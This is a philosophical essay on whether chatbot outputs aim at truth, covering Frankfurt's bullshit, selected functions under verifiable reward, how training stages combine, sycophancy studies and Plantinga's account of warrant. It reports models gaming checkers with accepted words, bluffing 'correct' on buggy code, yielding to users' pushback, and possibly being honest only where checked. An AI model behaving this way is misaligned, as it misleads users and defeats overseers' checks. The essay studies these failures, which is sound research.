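Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) argue that chatbots are indifferent to truth. They use Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit, which Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes at length. In this account, a liar wants to lead the hearer away from the truth, while a bullshitter hides that he doesn't care whether his statements are true, though they may be. Hicks and colleagues distinguish "hard" bullshit, which requires an attempt to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing, from "soft" bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for truth. They conclude that ChatGPT's outputs are at least soft bullshit.

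Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, broadly agrees with the comparison but finds a gap in the argument. If indifference to truth is a state of mind, a mindless machine can't be indifferent. If it is only the absence of an attitude, a mindless machine is automatically indifferent, but then it is doubtful that the machine says anything, much as the wind doesn't say "shhh" when it whistles through the trees.

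Fisher avoids both problems by defining bullshitting as answering a factual question with a claim that the model hasn't first assessed for truth. On this definition, models can bullshit but don't have to. Fisher once prompted ChatGPT about the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond, and it described the accident in detail, including the photographers and Major's good-natured smile. In November 2023, the same prompt produced a reply that there was no known record of such an incident. ChatGPT seemed to Fisher to have begun checking its answers, though the change could have had another cause.

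Both definitions handle some cases poorly. Wheeler's thermostat has no concern for truth, so its display would count as soft bullshit even when it shows the right temperature. Fisher's definition has trouble with a person who answers "Paris" immediately, without checking. The selection test handles both cases better because it depends on whether falsehoods would have led to correction in the past. The maker would have rejected a faulty thermostat, and a teacher would have corrected a pupil who said "Lyon". By this standard, the charge of indifference to truth applies to text prediction. It also applies to rater approval when the question is the poet's birthday, but not when it is the capital of France.

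*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* argues that present language models don't make assertions. Almotahari reserves "assertion" for passing on knowledge by giving one's word, which requires the ability to cooperate in conversation. A cooperative speaker has "discursive respect", which means taking proper account of the other person's conversational goal when deciding what to say, and acting accordingly. Anyone who benefits from this respect owes it in return, because giving none back would be taking advantage. But we don't owe language models this respect, so they can't be showing it to us, and if they are incapable of it, they can't cooperate or assert.

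Conversely, someone who thinks that a model does take users' goals into account could conclude that we owe it some respect. Even if Almotahari is right, we can still ask what function a model's outputs have. Almotahari suggests that models may pass on knowledge as reliable clocks do, by indicating something rather than informing anyone. A clock is supposed to show the right time even though it asserts nothing.

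### Truth, the answer key or the check

A disposition that verifiable reward has reinforced could have any of three functions, which are to give true answers, to give answers that agree with the key, or to produce outputs that pass the check. For a given output, let $T$ be 1 if it is true, $K$ be 1 if it agrees with the key, and $C$ be 1 if it passes, with each of them 0 otherwise. The reward is $C$. If the checker and its key never err, then

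$$T = K = C$$

for every answer the model gives in training. One could replace $C$ with $T$ or $K$ in the formula for an answer's advantage without changing a single number. The same updates would follow, and the same model would result. Nothing in the training record could therefore favour one of the three descriptions over the others.

The descriptions still differ on what counts as failure later. Suppose a model learned from a correct key to answer "Warsaw" when asked for Poland's capital, and Poland then moves its capital. The model's answer is now a failure if its function is to give true answers, but still a success if its function is to agree with that key.

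Although the reward is always $C$, a disposition's function can be more specific than passing the check. Every disposition that the reward reinforces helps the model to pass, just as every trait that natural selection favours helps an animal to survive or reproduce. Biologists give the eye a more specific function than survival, because "survival" leaves out how eyes help. Similarly, if a disposition passes by getting the answers right, saying so explains more about why training kept it than saying only that it passes.

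Choosing between truth and agreement with the answer key is harder. Philosophers have a similar dispute about animals. Shea takes the frog's target to be flies or food, because these explain why its disposition survived. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, Karen Neander holds that a toad's perceptual states represent small, dark, moving objects, because the states respond to such objects. Every fly the animal catches fits both descriptions.

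An answer key also resembles a training text. In both cases, the reward depends on what somebody wrote, and a fact matters only because it influenced the writer. But people usually maintain a key because they want it to be correct. If they find a false entry, they replace it, and the old answer stops earning a reward. Truth then affects training through how people choose the key's entries, and the strength of this effect depends on how often anybody checks them. Developers can do something similar for text prediction by choosing the text carefully, which Hofweber and colleagues list as another way of connecting a model to truth.

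Some checks need no stored answer. If a model claims that its program runs without an error on a certain input, the checker can run the program and base the reward on the result. Reynolds treats code execution as a "live" route for correction, because a new mismatch can reach the system and change what it produces. This helps a user only if the route remains available after training. A model that learned by having its programs run keeps the function it acquired, but it can't detect a new mistake if it can no longer run programs.

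Even with a perfect checker, the function of giving true answers differs from the function of avoiding false ones. Plain right-or-wrong reward gives a model no incentive to abstain, but TruthRL's penalty for wrong answers does. An answer that gives the wrong drug dose can then fail in its function even though the disposition that produced it worked as trained, as with a prey animal's false alarm.

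Only cases where truth, agreement and passing differ can provide evidence about which function a disposition has. The table lists some of these cases for a problem whose true answer is one half.

| Output | Stored key | True | Agrees with the key | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1/2" | 1/2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "0.5", with a checker that compares characters | 1/2 | Yes | Yes, in meaning | No |
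| "2" | 2, a misprint | No | Yes | Yes |
| "7", with a word that the checker wrongly accepts | 1/2 | No | No | Yes |

The reward always follows the last column. What a model's assertions are aimed at depends on which dispositions grow over many such cases. If the model keeps solving problems properly despite a few misprints, then it got most of the rewards that reinforced its problem-solving because its answers were true. If it learns to insert the accepted word, as Gupta and Joshi's model did in their arithmetic experiment, then the function of that habit is to pass the check. One model can have both dispositions.

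Researchers can also repeat the selection with one thing changed, which biologists usually can't do. They could train two copies of a model on the same problems, one with a correct answer key and the other with a key that has the same mistake in every problem of one type. If the second copy learned the mistake as readily as the first learned the truth, agreement with the key would explain the learning better than truth does.

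Some dispositions may have none of the three functions. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, a Qwen model wrote Python in more of its answers even after training on random rewards. So correct rewards may also reinforce such a habit for reasons unrelated to what the checker accepts, much as a trait can spread through a small population by chance.

Testing only the finished model is less informative. If researchers ask it a question for which they know the answer key is wrong, and it gives the key's answer, this suggests that the model has learned to predict the key. But it doesn't settle whether the answer is a success or a failure. A frog may snap at a pellet as readily as at a fly, even though snapping isn't for catching pellets. To find out why training kept the model's disposition, the researchers would have to correct the key and train the model again.

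## How the three objectives combine in one model

A chatbot's habits come from several stages of training in a row, which can favour different answers to the same question. Text prediction gives the model a starting tendency, rater approval may push it towards flattery, and verifiable reward may push it back towards the truth. In an idealised picture of training, these effects add together.

### Adding up the tilts

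Suppose that developers first train on approval, with reward $r_1$ and tilt strength $k_1$, and then on a checker's verdicts, with reward $r_2$ and strength $k_2$. The second stage uses the model from the first as its reference. With the usual penalty for moving away from the reference, each stage multiplies an answer's probability by its own factor $e^{kr}$. If $\pi_0$ is the policy after text prediction, the final policy is

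$$\pi_2(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{k_1 r_1(y)}\, e^{k_2 r_2(y)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The two factors multiply, so the order of the stages makes no difference. For a true answer $t$ and a false answer $f$, dividing one probability by the other removes $Z$, and taking logarithms gives

$$\ln\frac{\pi_2(t)}{\pi_2(f)} = \ln\frac{\pi_0(t)}{\pi_0(f)} + k_1\big[r_1(t) - r_1(f)\big] + k_2\big[r_2(t) - r_2(f)\big]$$

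Each reward stage changes the log-odds of the true answer by its reward gap times its strength. Suppose a model gets some question right 70% of the time after text prediction, which is log-odds of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. Raters score a flattering falsehood 1 point higher than the true answer, so training on their approval at strength 1 lowers the log-odds to −0.15, or 46%. The checker then gives the true answer 1 and the falsehood 0, so training at strength 2 raises the log-odds to 1.85, or 86%. If the checker came first, the rate would rise to 95% and then fall to the same 86%.

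| Rewards that cover the question | Log-odds of the true answer | How often the model is right |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.85 | 70% |
| Approval only | −0.15 | 46% |
| Checker only | 2.85 | 95% |
| Both, in either order | 1.85 | 86% |

On questions the checker never covers, the rate stays at 46%, however well the model does on other questions. Even on checked questions, the later stage offsets the effect of the earlier one but doesn't remove it. If developers had trained on approval at strength 4, the model would be right only 24% of the time with both rewards.

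That result depends on the second stage's reference model. If the penalty were instead based on distance from the original base model, the approval term would drop out of the formula, and the model would be right 95% of the time on checked questions. Without any penalty, the ideal policy would be right every time on those questions, regardless of the earlier stages.

Log-odds also add up in Bayes' rule, where each independent piece of evidence raises or lowers the log-odds of a hypothesis. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) argues that a calibrated reward makes penalised training a Bayesian update. If $c(y)$ is the probability that answer $y$ is correct, and the reward is $\ln c(y)$ at strength 1, the new policy is proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,c(y)$. Bayes' rule gives the same result when the old probabilities are updated on the answer being correct. An approval gap of 1 has the same effect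 as evidence that multiplies the odds of the falsehood against the truth by 2.7, but raters who just like being flattered have no such evidence.

### What the addition leaves out

In the formula, the probabilities for each prompt can change without affecting those for any other prompt. A real model uses the same parameters to answer every question, so training on one question can change its answers to others. Shapira and colleagues point out that practical algorithms only approximate the formula, and do so best near the end of training in a model flexible enough to represent the ideal policy.

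Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, work out the size of this effect for a single small training step. If $x_j$ is the log-odds of an answer to question $j$, a step on other questions changes it by approximately

$$\Delta x_j \approx \eta \sum_i P_i \,(g_i \cdot g_j)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $P_i$ is the reward's push on question $i$, and $g_i$ is the direction of parameter change that raises $x_i$ fastest. When $g_i$ and $g_j$ point in similar directions, training on question $i$ moves $x_j$ the same way as $x_i$.

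In the invented example, suppose that training with the checker shifts the log-odds of a right answer on an unchecked question by 30% as much as on a checked one. The log-odds rise by 0.6, and the model goes from being right 46% of the time to 61%. If the effect is the same size but in the opposite direction, accuracy falls to 32%. The idealised calculation assumes that training with the checker has no effect on unchecked questions.

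Bottman and Oblomkov tested what happens when a checker can confirm one verdict but not the other. A failing input proves that a program has a bug, but passed tests can't rule one out. In their scheme, a model that says "correct" always earns $b$, and one that says "buggy" earns $r$ if the checker accepts its example of a failing input. If the model's examples are valid in a share $p$ of attempts, an honest attempt on a buggy program earns $pr$ on average, while bluffing by saying "correct" earns $b$. In runs where $pr/b$ started above 1, the model never ended up bluffing on most questions.

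They also ran the experiment with logic problems, where the model had to say whether a conclusion followed from some facts and rules. One model initially gave valid proofs in 66% of its honest attempts, and they set the rewards so that $pr/b$ was 0.92. After 160 training steps, it gave the honest verdict on at most 47% of the problems where bluffing was possible. They first trained another copy by rewarding only valid proofs, which raised its success rate to 77%. When they then trained this copy with the same rewards as the first model, $pr/b$ was about 1.07, and it stayed at least 67% honest in all three runs.

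So the order of training can matter greatly. An ideal learner maximizing only reward would have become honest in both cases, because a valid proof earned about 1.4 times as much reward as a bluff. But the first model learned to bluff while its proofs were still unreliable. It then attempted fewer proofs, which left the checker little to reinforce.

Increasing the reward for honesty also made some models report bugs that weren't there. When $pr/b$ was 3, two programming models ended up calling about half of the correct programs buggy, although they got no reward for that verdict on those programs. They had learned to report bugs from programs where doing so was rewarded, and this carried over to correct code. All of these models were small, and the researchers deliberately rewarded unchecked verdicts, but ordinary training can do the same whenever a set of tests misses a bug.

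### Which stage makes a model give way?

Two studies from October 2026 tracked sycophancy through the training stages of openly available models. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, by Yao and colleagues, covers 13 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from five lineages, each made up of a base model and the versions trained from it. The researchers asked factual multiple-choice questions from four datasets, with and without an added sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and measured the probability the model gave to each option.

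Their measurements use the same log-odds as the idealised calculation. A model's lead is the log-odds of its own answer against the suggested one, and the push is how much the suggestion reduces that lead. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. A push of 2 changes the answer of a model with a lead of 1 but not that of a model with a lead of 4, though it shifts the log-odds of both equally. Post-training made the typical lead 2 to 20 times larger, so a released model can change its answers less often than its base model even when the user's opinion shifts its log-odds just as much.

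Every base model already gave a professor's opinion more weight than an unreliable stranger's. The researchers picked ten such comparisons between sources or wordings, and in 196 of 200 cases the released model and its base model gave more weight to the same side. But simply mentioning that B is one of the options had at least half the effect of a professor saying that the answer is B, so much of the effect does not come from deference.

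The pattern was different when a user challenged a correct answer. After the reply "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their correct answers, but every post-trained version dropped them more often than its base model did. In both lineages with public intermediate stages, this change was already present after training on chosen answers, so it did not begin with rater approval. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers then made it less common in Tulu 3 and more common in OLMo 2.

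Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, 504 of them from text prediction. Most of their tests used 240 short moral accounts, such as one whose narrator put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, once as "wrong" and once as "acceptable". The user then stated an opinion, challenged the verdict or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict. Their main measure is

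$$S = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{v}\big[\text{flip}(v, \text{opposing opinion}) - \text{flip}(v, \text{neutral remark})\big]$$

where $v$ is the planted verdict and flip is the probability that the model drops it. The subtraction matters because models often drop planted verdicts without any pressure. Late in its text prediction training, OLMo 3 7B did so 46% of the time after the neutral remark, and an opposing opinion added another 24 points.

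In most lineages, models already gave way before any post-training. In OLMo 3 7B, $S$ rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps when the developers added text containing instructions and replies. Text prediction can therefore teach a model to give way if the text shows assistants giving way. In Apertus 8B, an open Swiss model, $S$ changed little until the model was trained on chosen answers. Across 29 lineages, post-training typically changed $S$ by about 0.11, raising it in some and lowering it in others.

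| | Yao and colleagues | Huang and Cai |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 13 checkpoints, 5 lineages | 741 checkpoints, 30 lineages |
| Questions | Factual, multiple choice | Mostly moral, with factual claims at some checkpoints |
| First answer | The model's own, if correct | A verdict that the researchers wrote |
| Base models when a user objects | Mostly keep their answer | Often give way |

Differences in study design explain part of the disagreement about base models. A model's own correct answer usually has a lead over the alternatives, which makes the model less likely to give it up. A planted verdict may contradict what the model would have said, so giving it up may be a correction, which Huang and Cai count as yielding. But this can't be the whole explanation, because on factual claims OLMo 3 7B Instruct followed the user about as much when the planted verdict was correct (0.42) as when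 it was false (0.38).

The subject and the model also matter. The OLMo 3 7B base model had an $S$ of 0.54 on moral accounts and 0.39 on factual claims, while the Llama 3.1 8B base model scored only 0.06 on the same claims. The base models that Yao and colleagues tested included Llama but not OLMo 3. Even for Llama, the two studies don't fully agree. Yao and colleagues found that the base model switched to another answer about half the time when the user named one. They did not subtract a neutral-reply baseline, so some of the switching may have had nothing to do with the user's opinion.

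Huang and Cai also tried to predict which questions each released model yields on, using its earlier checkpoints and allowing for verdicts that a checkpoint drops without pressure. Using the base model's pattern typically removed only 3% of the remaining prediction error. For Tulu 3 8B, using the checkpoint after preference training removed 85%, whereas using a different model trained from the same base removed 19%. On the peanut account, an opposing opinion raised one Llama-based model's chance of dropping its verdict from 12% to 94%, but another's only from 49% to 60%.

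Reinforcement learning straight from the base model seems to preserve more of the original pattern. For versions of OLMo 3 7B trained this way on mathematics and on code, the base model removed more than 90% of the error when the conversation used plain speaker labels, and 58–76% in the usual chat format. That training may simply have changed the model less. Neither study isolates the effect of one objective, because the data, the length of training and the objective all change between stages.

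### From checkable questions to the rest

If honesty learned on mathematics carried over to marriage advice, developers would not need a checker for that advice. Whether it carries over is hard to test, because measuring whether an answer is true requires some way to check it. Researchers therefore use questions left out of training that somebody can still check, or they ask judges which open-ended answer is better and so measure approval again.

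In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the prompts from that of the reward. They trained copies of one base model, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, on 5,000 prompts each. The prompts were competition mathematics problems or open-ended requests, and the reward came from either an answer key or a reward model. Another language model judged the quality of the copies' open-ended answers on two sets of requests, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

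| Training | MATH-500 accuracy | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, answer key | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Open-ended requests, reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on mathematics improved open-ended answers, but much less than training on open-ended requests did. A model that had never trained against an answer key did almost as well at mathematics as one that had. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may encode some aspects of correctness. But Shao and colleagues found that Qwen models can also improve at mathematics under random rewards, so training on open-ended requests may have brought out existing ability instead of teaching the model anything about truth.

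Hard science questions are a closer test of factual truth, and neither kind of prompt targeted them. On one set of these questions, GPQA, accuracy stayed at 43.4% after training on mathematics with the answer key and rose to 49.0% after training on open-ended requests. With two smaller reward models, accuracy was 41.9% and 42.9%, so the gain may be due to chance.

Bhaskar and colleagues, who trained models to reason before answering open-ended requests, also found that reasoning learned on mathematics transfers poorly to chat. Their own models beat several mathematics-trained ones by 10 to 25 points on average in chat and creative writing. Factual knowledge improved little alongside these gains in approval. During reinforcement learning, their best Llama model's average chat score rose from 19.4 to 44.0, but its score on PopQA, a test of obscure facts, rose only from 32.5 to 34.0, and its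 score on a broad knowledge exam fell from 70.6 to 70.0.

Training a model to state its confidence honestly shows clearer signs of transfer. After Damani and colleagues trained a model on HotpotQA with a reward for calibration, its stated confidence became more informative on six other question sets. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, the model was more confident in the right one 68% of the time, up from 54% before training. When it was trained with right-or-wrong rewards instead, the figure was 50%, which is chance. They suggest that the model may have learned to reason about uncertainty in general, or that calibration draws on the same internal representations as problem solving. However, all six sets have answer keys, so the result doesn't show that the improvement transfers to questions whose answers can't be checked.

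Unwanted behaviors also transfer. Models trained with verifiable rewards decline fewer unanswerable questions. They also attempt many more factual questions, according to *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025). The effect on overall hallucination may depend on the other training stages. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites evidence that imitation followed by verifiable reward can reduce hallucination, while either alone tends to increase it, but notes that researchers still dispute the effect of the full sequence.

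Training a model to imitate honest answers can also make it more honest on questions outside its training. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) found that a model trained to admit its factual mistakes also became more likely to disclose instructions it had been told to keep secret.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a general reason not to count on such transfer. It distinguishes truthfulness, which is saying what is true, from honesty, which is saying what one believes, and warns that rewarding truthfulness in training may still produce a system that is dishonest outside the training questions. Suppose one model reports its best estimate of the facts on every question, and another does so only where it expects its answer to be checked. Both earn the same reward in training and differ only on unchecked questions, so the reward alone doesn't determine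 which one training produces. The experiments suggest which one a given method tends to produce.

### Ways of mixing the rewards

Most developers train in sequence. Yin and colleagues compared both orders, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

| Training sequence | MATH-500 accuracy | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with an answer key, then requests with a reward model | 83.2% | 48.8% | 80.3% |
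| Requests with a reward model, then mathematics with an answer key | 80.4% | 52.2% | 80.2% |

The differences are small here, but when checkable questions from many subjects replaced the mathematics problems, the AlpacaEval win rate was 50.1% with the checker first and 60.4% with the reward model first. The idealised formula does not predict equal results in this case, since it assumes a penalty. Training with the reward model first and the checker last gave the higher AlpacaEval score with both sets of questions, so the last stage did not simply override the first.

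Developers can also mix verifiable and open-ended tasks in a single run and choose the reward by task type. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes runs that use a checker for verifiable tasks and a reward model for the rest. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes the same division for a model that handles images and text. Its developers use a language model to check answers to questions with a known solution. For open-ended tasks, they use learned preferences, with penalties meant to stop the policy from exploiting those preferences.

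In the invented example, this division would leave the model right 95% of the time on checked questions and 46% on the others, if training on one type had no effect on the other. Yin and colleagues' results suggest that it does. They trained on equal numbers of mathematics problems and open-ended requests, scoring the mathematics with either the reward model or the answer key. Using the answer key raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 78.6% to 81.0% but lowered the AlpacaEval win rate from 54.0% to 46.5%, even though the same reward model scored the open-ended responses in both cases.

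A third approach scores every answer both ways and adds the scores. The result depends on the weight given to each score, as in this example, which uses invented approval scores between 0 and 1.

| Answer | Checker | Approval | 30% checker, 70% approval | Half and half | Checker times approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and clear | 1 | 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| True but blunt | 1 | 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
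| False but flattering | 0 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0 |

With a weight of 30% on the checker, the flattering falsehood scores higher than the blunt truth. The blunt truth scores higher only when the checker's weight is above about 41%. But a weight that works for one question may fail for another, because the spread of a reward model's scores can vary between questions.

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) tried weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on the checker, and all performed poorly. It got better results by keeping the reward model's scores within limits set by the checker's verdict. Approval can then help the policy choose between two correct answers, or two wrong ones, but a wrong answer that raters like can't score higher than a correct one.

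Multiplying the scores also stops a wrong answer from earning a reward just because people like it. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) multiplies a checker's verdict by a second model's score for how closely the output resembles human demonstrations, which combines verifiable reward with something like the aim of text prediction. Multiplying the scores instead of adding them made little difference in bug fixing, but a large difference in a programming task where the model could easily trick the checker. Adding the scores still rewarded a trick that passed the check, even if it looked nothing like human work, whereas multiplying them gave it no reward once the second model detected it.

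All these methods for combining two scores require a checker that can grade the answer. No such checker exists for advice about a marriage, so the reward depends only on rater approval.

### An aim for each type of question

In the additive formula, different terms can determine the model's answers to different questions. On the checked questions in the example, the checker has the largest effect, adding 2 to the log-odds, compared with 0.85 from text prediction and −1 from approval. On the unchecked questions, approval outweighs text prediction. On questions that neither reward covers, the model's answer depends only on frequencies in the training text. A single answer to whether the whole model is aimed at truth would average over these cases, so it would depend on how many questions of each type were asked.

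Huang and Cai's results give a practical reason to avoid such averages. Two models can yield equally often overall but on different questions, so a single sycophancy score would not tell a user which answers to doubt. They looked for the fifth of moral questions on which Tulu 3 70B gave way most. A list based on the checkpoint just before its final stage was 90% correct, compared with 50% for a list based on another model trained from the same base. (A random list would be 20% correct.)

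Here, two questions are of the same type if training on one changes the answer to the other in the same direction, which the product $g_i \cdot g_j$ measures. These types may differ from the categories developers use to sort their data. For example, a model might handle a dosage calculation like a school arithmetic problem, where a checker rewarded correct answers, or like a worried user's request for reassurance, where raters rewarded comfort.

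A single reply can also contain claims shaped by different objectives. Suppose a user pastes in a business plan and asks for an opinion. The model may add up the costs correctly because a checker rewarded correct sums, name the right tax office because nearly everyone who writes about it gets it right, and call the idea promising because raters liked encouragement.

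## Whether any of these objectives confers warrant

Suppose the reply about the business plan is right about the sums, the tax office and the promise of the idea. A user who believes it has three true beliefs, but may not know all three things. Similarly, someone who looks at a stopped clock at noon, when its hands happen to show twelve, has a true belief about the time but doesn't know the time. That belief lacks warrant, which a true belief needs to count as knowledge. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga's account of warrant gives an important place to an aim at truth, so it can be used to test the three objectives.

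### Plantinga's four conditions

In *Warrant and Proper Function*, Plantinga (1993) builds his account of warrant by adding conditions in response to counterexamples. His first condition is that the believer's faculties work properly. If a brain injury makes someone believe many odd things, the few that turn out true aren't knowledge.

Healthy faculties can still be in the wrong place. Plantinga imagines a traveller who wakes on a planet where the elephants are invisible and emit a radiation that makes humans believe a trumpet is sounding nearby. Nothing is wrong with the traveller's mind. If an elephant wanders past while a trumpet happens to be sounding in a soundproof booth, the traveller's belief is true but isn't knowledge. The environment must therefore resemble the one for which the faculties were designed. (By a "design plan" Plantinga means the way a thing is supposed to work, and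 he allows that evolution might supply one.)

Some healthy faculties in ordinary surroundings produce beliefs for the sake of comfort or survival. A gravely ill patient may be more confident of recovery than the statistics justify because confidence helps people recover. A climber may believe he can leap a crevasse because believing it helps him leap. Neither belief counts as knowledge, even if it turns out to be true, so Plantinga holds that a belief has warrant only if the part of the mind's design that produces it is aimed at truth. He also considers a patient whose illness disables this optimism, and who concludes from the statistics that the chances are poor. This belief has warrant despite the malfunction, because the parts of the mind that are aimed at truth are working.

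A design can also aim at truth and fail. In Plantinga's example, a well-meaning but incompetent angel sets out to make creatures with true beliefs, but nearly everything they believe is absurd, and any true beliefs they have are true by luck. The last condition is therefore that beliefs formed according to the design, in the right environment, must have a high probability of being true.

Warrant comes in degrees, and a well-designed mind holds a belief more firmly when the belief has more warrant. In Plantinga's example, someone reads about a 53-car pile-up in an unreliable newspaper and believes it as firmly as 2 + 1 = 3. That reader isn't thinking as a person should, and the belief has little warrant.

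Plantinga later conceded that the four conditions don't quite suffice. In a case that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he says he owns a Chevrolet van. He doesn't know that a football coach's staff have just towed and destroyed it, or that he has just won another one in a contest. His belief is true by accident, although his mind is working properly and his general environment is suitable. He therefore added a requirement that the immediate circumstances be favourable too, but he has rejected several of his own attempts to define "favourable".

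### Would reliability be enough?

Reliabilists think most of this is unnecessary. In the simplest version of their view, a belief has warrant if the process behind it usually yields true beliefs, whatever that process is for.

Boyce and Plantinga (2012), in *Proper Functionalism*, describe the standard counterexample, in which a man called Sam has a brain lesion that gives him many false beliefs but also makes him believe that he has a brain lesion. The process that produces this last belief is never wrong, because it occurs only in people with the lesion. Sam has no evidence that he is ill and thinks he simply has an original mind. His belief that he has a lesion is true and reliably produced, but he doesn't seem to know that he has one. On Boyce and Plantinga's account, this is because the lesion is no part of how a mind is supposed to work, so the belief is true only by accident.

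Bardon (2007) replies in *Reliabilism, proper function, and serendipitous malfunction* that accounts based on function either fail on cases that reliabilism can handle or do no better on cases that are difficult for reliabilism. The best-known case against requiring a function is the Swampman thought experiment, in which lightning destroys the philosopher Donald Davidson beside a swamp and, by chance, turns a dead tree into an exact duplicate of him. The duplicate walks off, sees a tree and believes there is a tree. Ernest Sosa argued that Swampman could soon have warranted beliefs, although nobody designed him and he has no evolutionary history.

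Boyce and Plantinga answer that Swampman might acquire a design plan by accident. If he doesn't, they think his true beliefs are like the true belief someone gets from a stopped clock. Boyce and Moon, whose argument the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, challenge the intuition. They say it rests on the assumption that two creatures who form a belief in the same way, in similar surroundings, must have equal warrant, and they offer counterexamples to that assumption.

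The Swampman thought experiment can be applied to language models. Suppose a failing disk came by chance to hold exactly the parameters of a well-trained chatbot. This copy would give the same answers as the original with the same reliability, so a simple reliabilist must treat the two alike. On Plantinga's account, it is doubtful that the copy's answers have warrant, because no part of the copy has the function of giving true answers. The difference has some practical importance, because a user who knows how the original was trained has a reason to expect true answers to certain untested questions, while anyone who came across the copy would have to test it first.

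A second difficulty for reliabilism, which applies directly to chatbots, is that the reliability of a process depends on how broadly one describes it. Suppose a chatbot correctly answers 99% of 900 questions about capitals and 1% of 100 questions about strangers' birthdays. It is right 89% of the time as a process for answering factual questions, but almost never as a process for giving birthdays. The one birthday it gets right would have a good deal of warrant under the first description and almost none under the second. Plantinga makes this objection to reliabilism but denies that it affects his own view, since he doesn't equate the degree of warrant with the reliability of a faculty.

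### Which condition fails, and for which questions

Plantinga wrote about people's beliefs, but he says computers have design plans too. *Ontology and Cognitive Outcomes* (2020) compares warrant to an algorithm that people have designed and vetted for one type of data. The algorithm functions properly only on that type of data, and no one should trust its output on other data without verifying it independently. For a language model, one can apply the conditions for warrant to the disposition that produced an assertion, and count that disposition as working properly when it does what training shaped it to do.

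The condition of an aim at truth is harder to apply, because the aim could be what the developers wanted or the disposition's selected function, meaning the effect that explains why training kept the disposition. Often an answer lacks warrant on either reading, and the choice only changes which condition it fails. Suppose a chatbot repeats the knuckle myth because the myth was common in its training text. If selected function counts, the answer fails the condition of an aim at truth. If the developers' wishes count, the aim is present, but the developers are in the position of the incompetent angel and the answer fails the condition of success. The choice matters for "Paris", because that answer is very probably true and only the aim is in dispute.

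| Objective and assertion | Aim at truth | Probably true | Suitable environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction: the capital of France | Only in what developers want | Yes | Yes |
| Text prediction: the knuckle myth | Only in what developers want | No | Yes |
| Rater approval: the capital, with raters who know it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rater approval: praise for a business plan | Only in what developers want | Only if most plans are good | Yes |
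| Verifiable reward: a sum of a familiar kind | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Verifiable reward: a guess at a stranger's birthday | Yes | No | Yes |
| Verifiable reward: a problem with a condition missing | Yes | For complete problems | No |

The developers' wishes matter less than this suggests, because Plantinga requires the aim at truth to be direct. A straight stick looks bent in water because eyes without that illusion would have been too much worse in other ways. The illusion is part of a good compromise, but it doesn't itself serve truth, so a belief based on it has no warrant. Similarly, developers who want true answers still train on pages that repeat myths, because checking every page by hand would cost too much.

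When "Paris" comes from text prediction, it doesn't seem to be true merely by accident, since people write "Paris" because it is the capital. Reynolds calls this kind of link derivative answerability. Writers corrected one another against the facts, and those corrections survive in the text and shape what the model produces. The link depends on the corrections having been made against the facts. Dense propaganda can leave equally lasting traces in a model, but party discipline and the audience's response shaped it.

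On this view, text prediction confers no warrant of its own but can pass on some of the writers' warrant, as a copyist does. However, models reproduce details poorly. Reynolds predicts that a model working from text alone will do well in fields with dense, stable records but will fabricate the quotations, identifiers and author lists that those fields rely on to correct mistakes.

Rater approval can fail the aim condition even when the answer is true. Suppose a user says that the capital of Australia is Canberra and the model agrees, but would also have agreed if the user had said Sydney. The agreement is correct but has no more warrant than the patient's optimism. Reynolds points out that such a model is still in touch with some facts, because what raters like is itself a fact. A sycophantic model tracks that fact accurately, but what raters like doesn't determine which city is Australia's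 capital.

Verifiable reward has the best claim to be aimed at truth, at least if the answer key is sound and people correct the mistakes they find in it. (Whether the aim is then truth or agreement with the key is debatable, and the table lists it as truth despite this doubt.) Its typical failure is to aim at truth without reliably reaching it. For example, right-or-wrong grading encourages a model to guess a birthday it doesn't know, and the guess is almost certainly wrong. Penalizing errors helps, and so does having the model state its confidence honestly. If a drug dose has a 51% chance of being right, stating it flatly has little warrant, but "there is about a 51% chance that this is the dose" may have plenty.

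The environment condition fails when people use a model outside the range it was trained on. A model trained only on problems with solutions may be working exactly as it should when it answers 37 to the blackboard problem with a condition missing. It is in the same position as the traveller among the invisible elephants. Time can also change the environment. Suppose a model's training ends in March, a minister resigns in April and the prime minister reappoints her in May. In June the model correctly names her as minister, but its answer is right by luck, as Plantinga's was about his van.

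A checker that ran during training doesn't help with this because, as Reynolds argues, it can correct a model only on what it covers and only while it runs.

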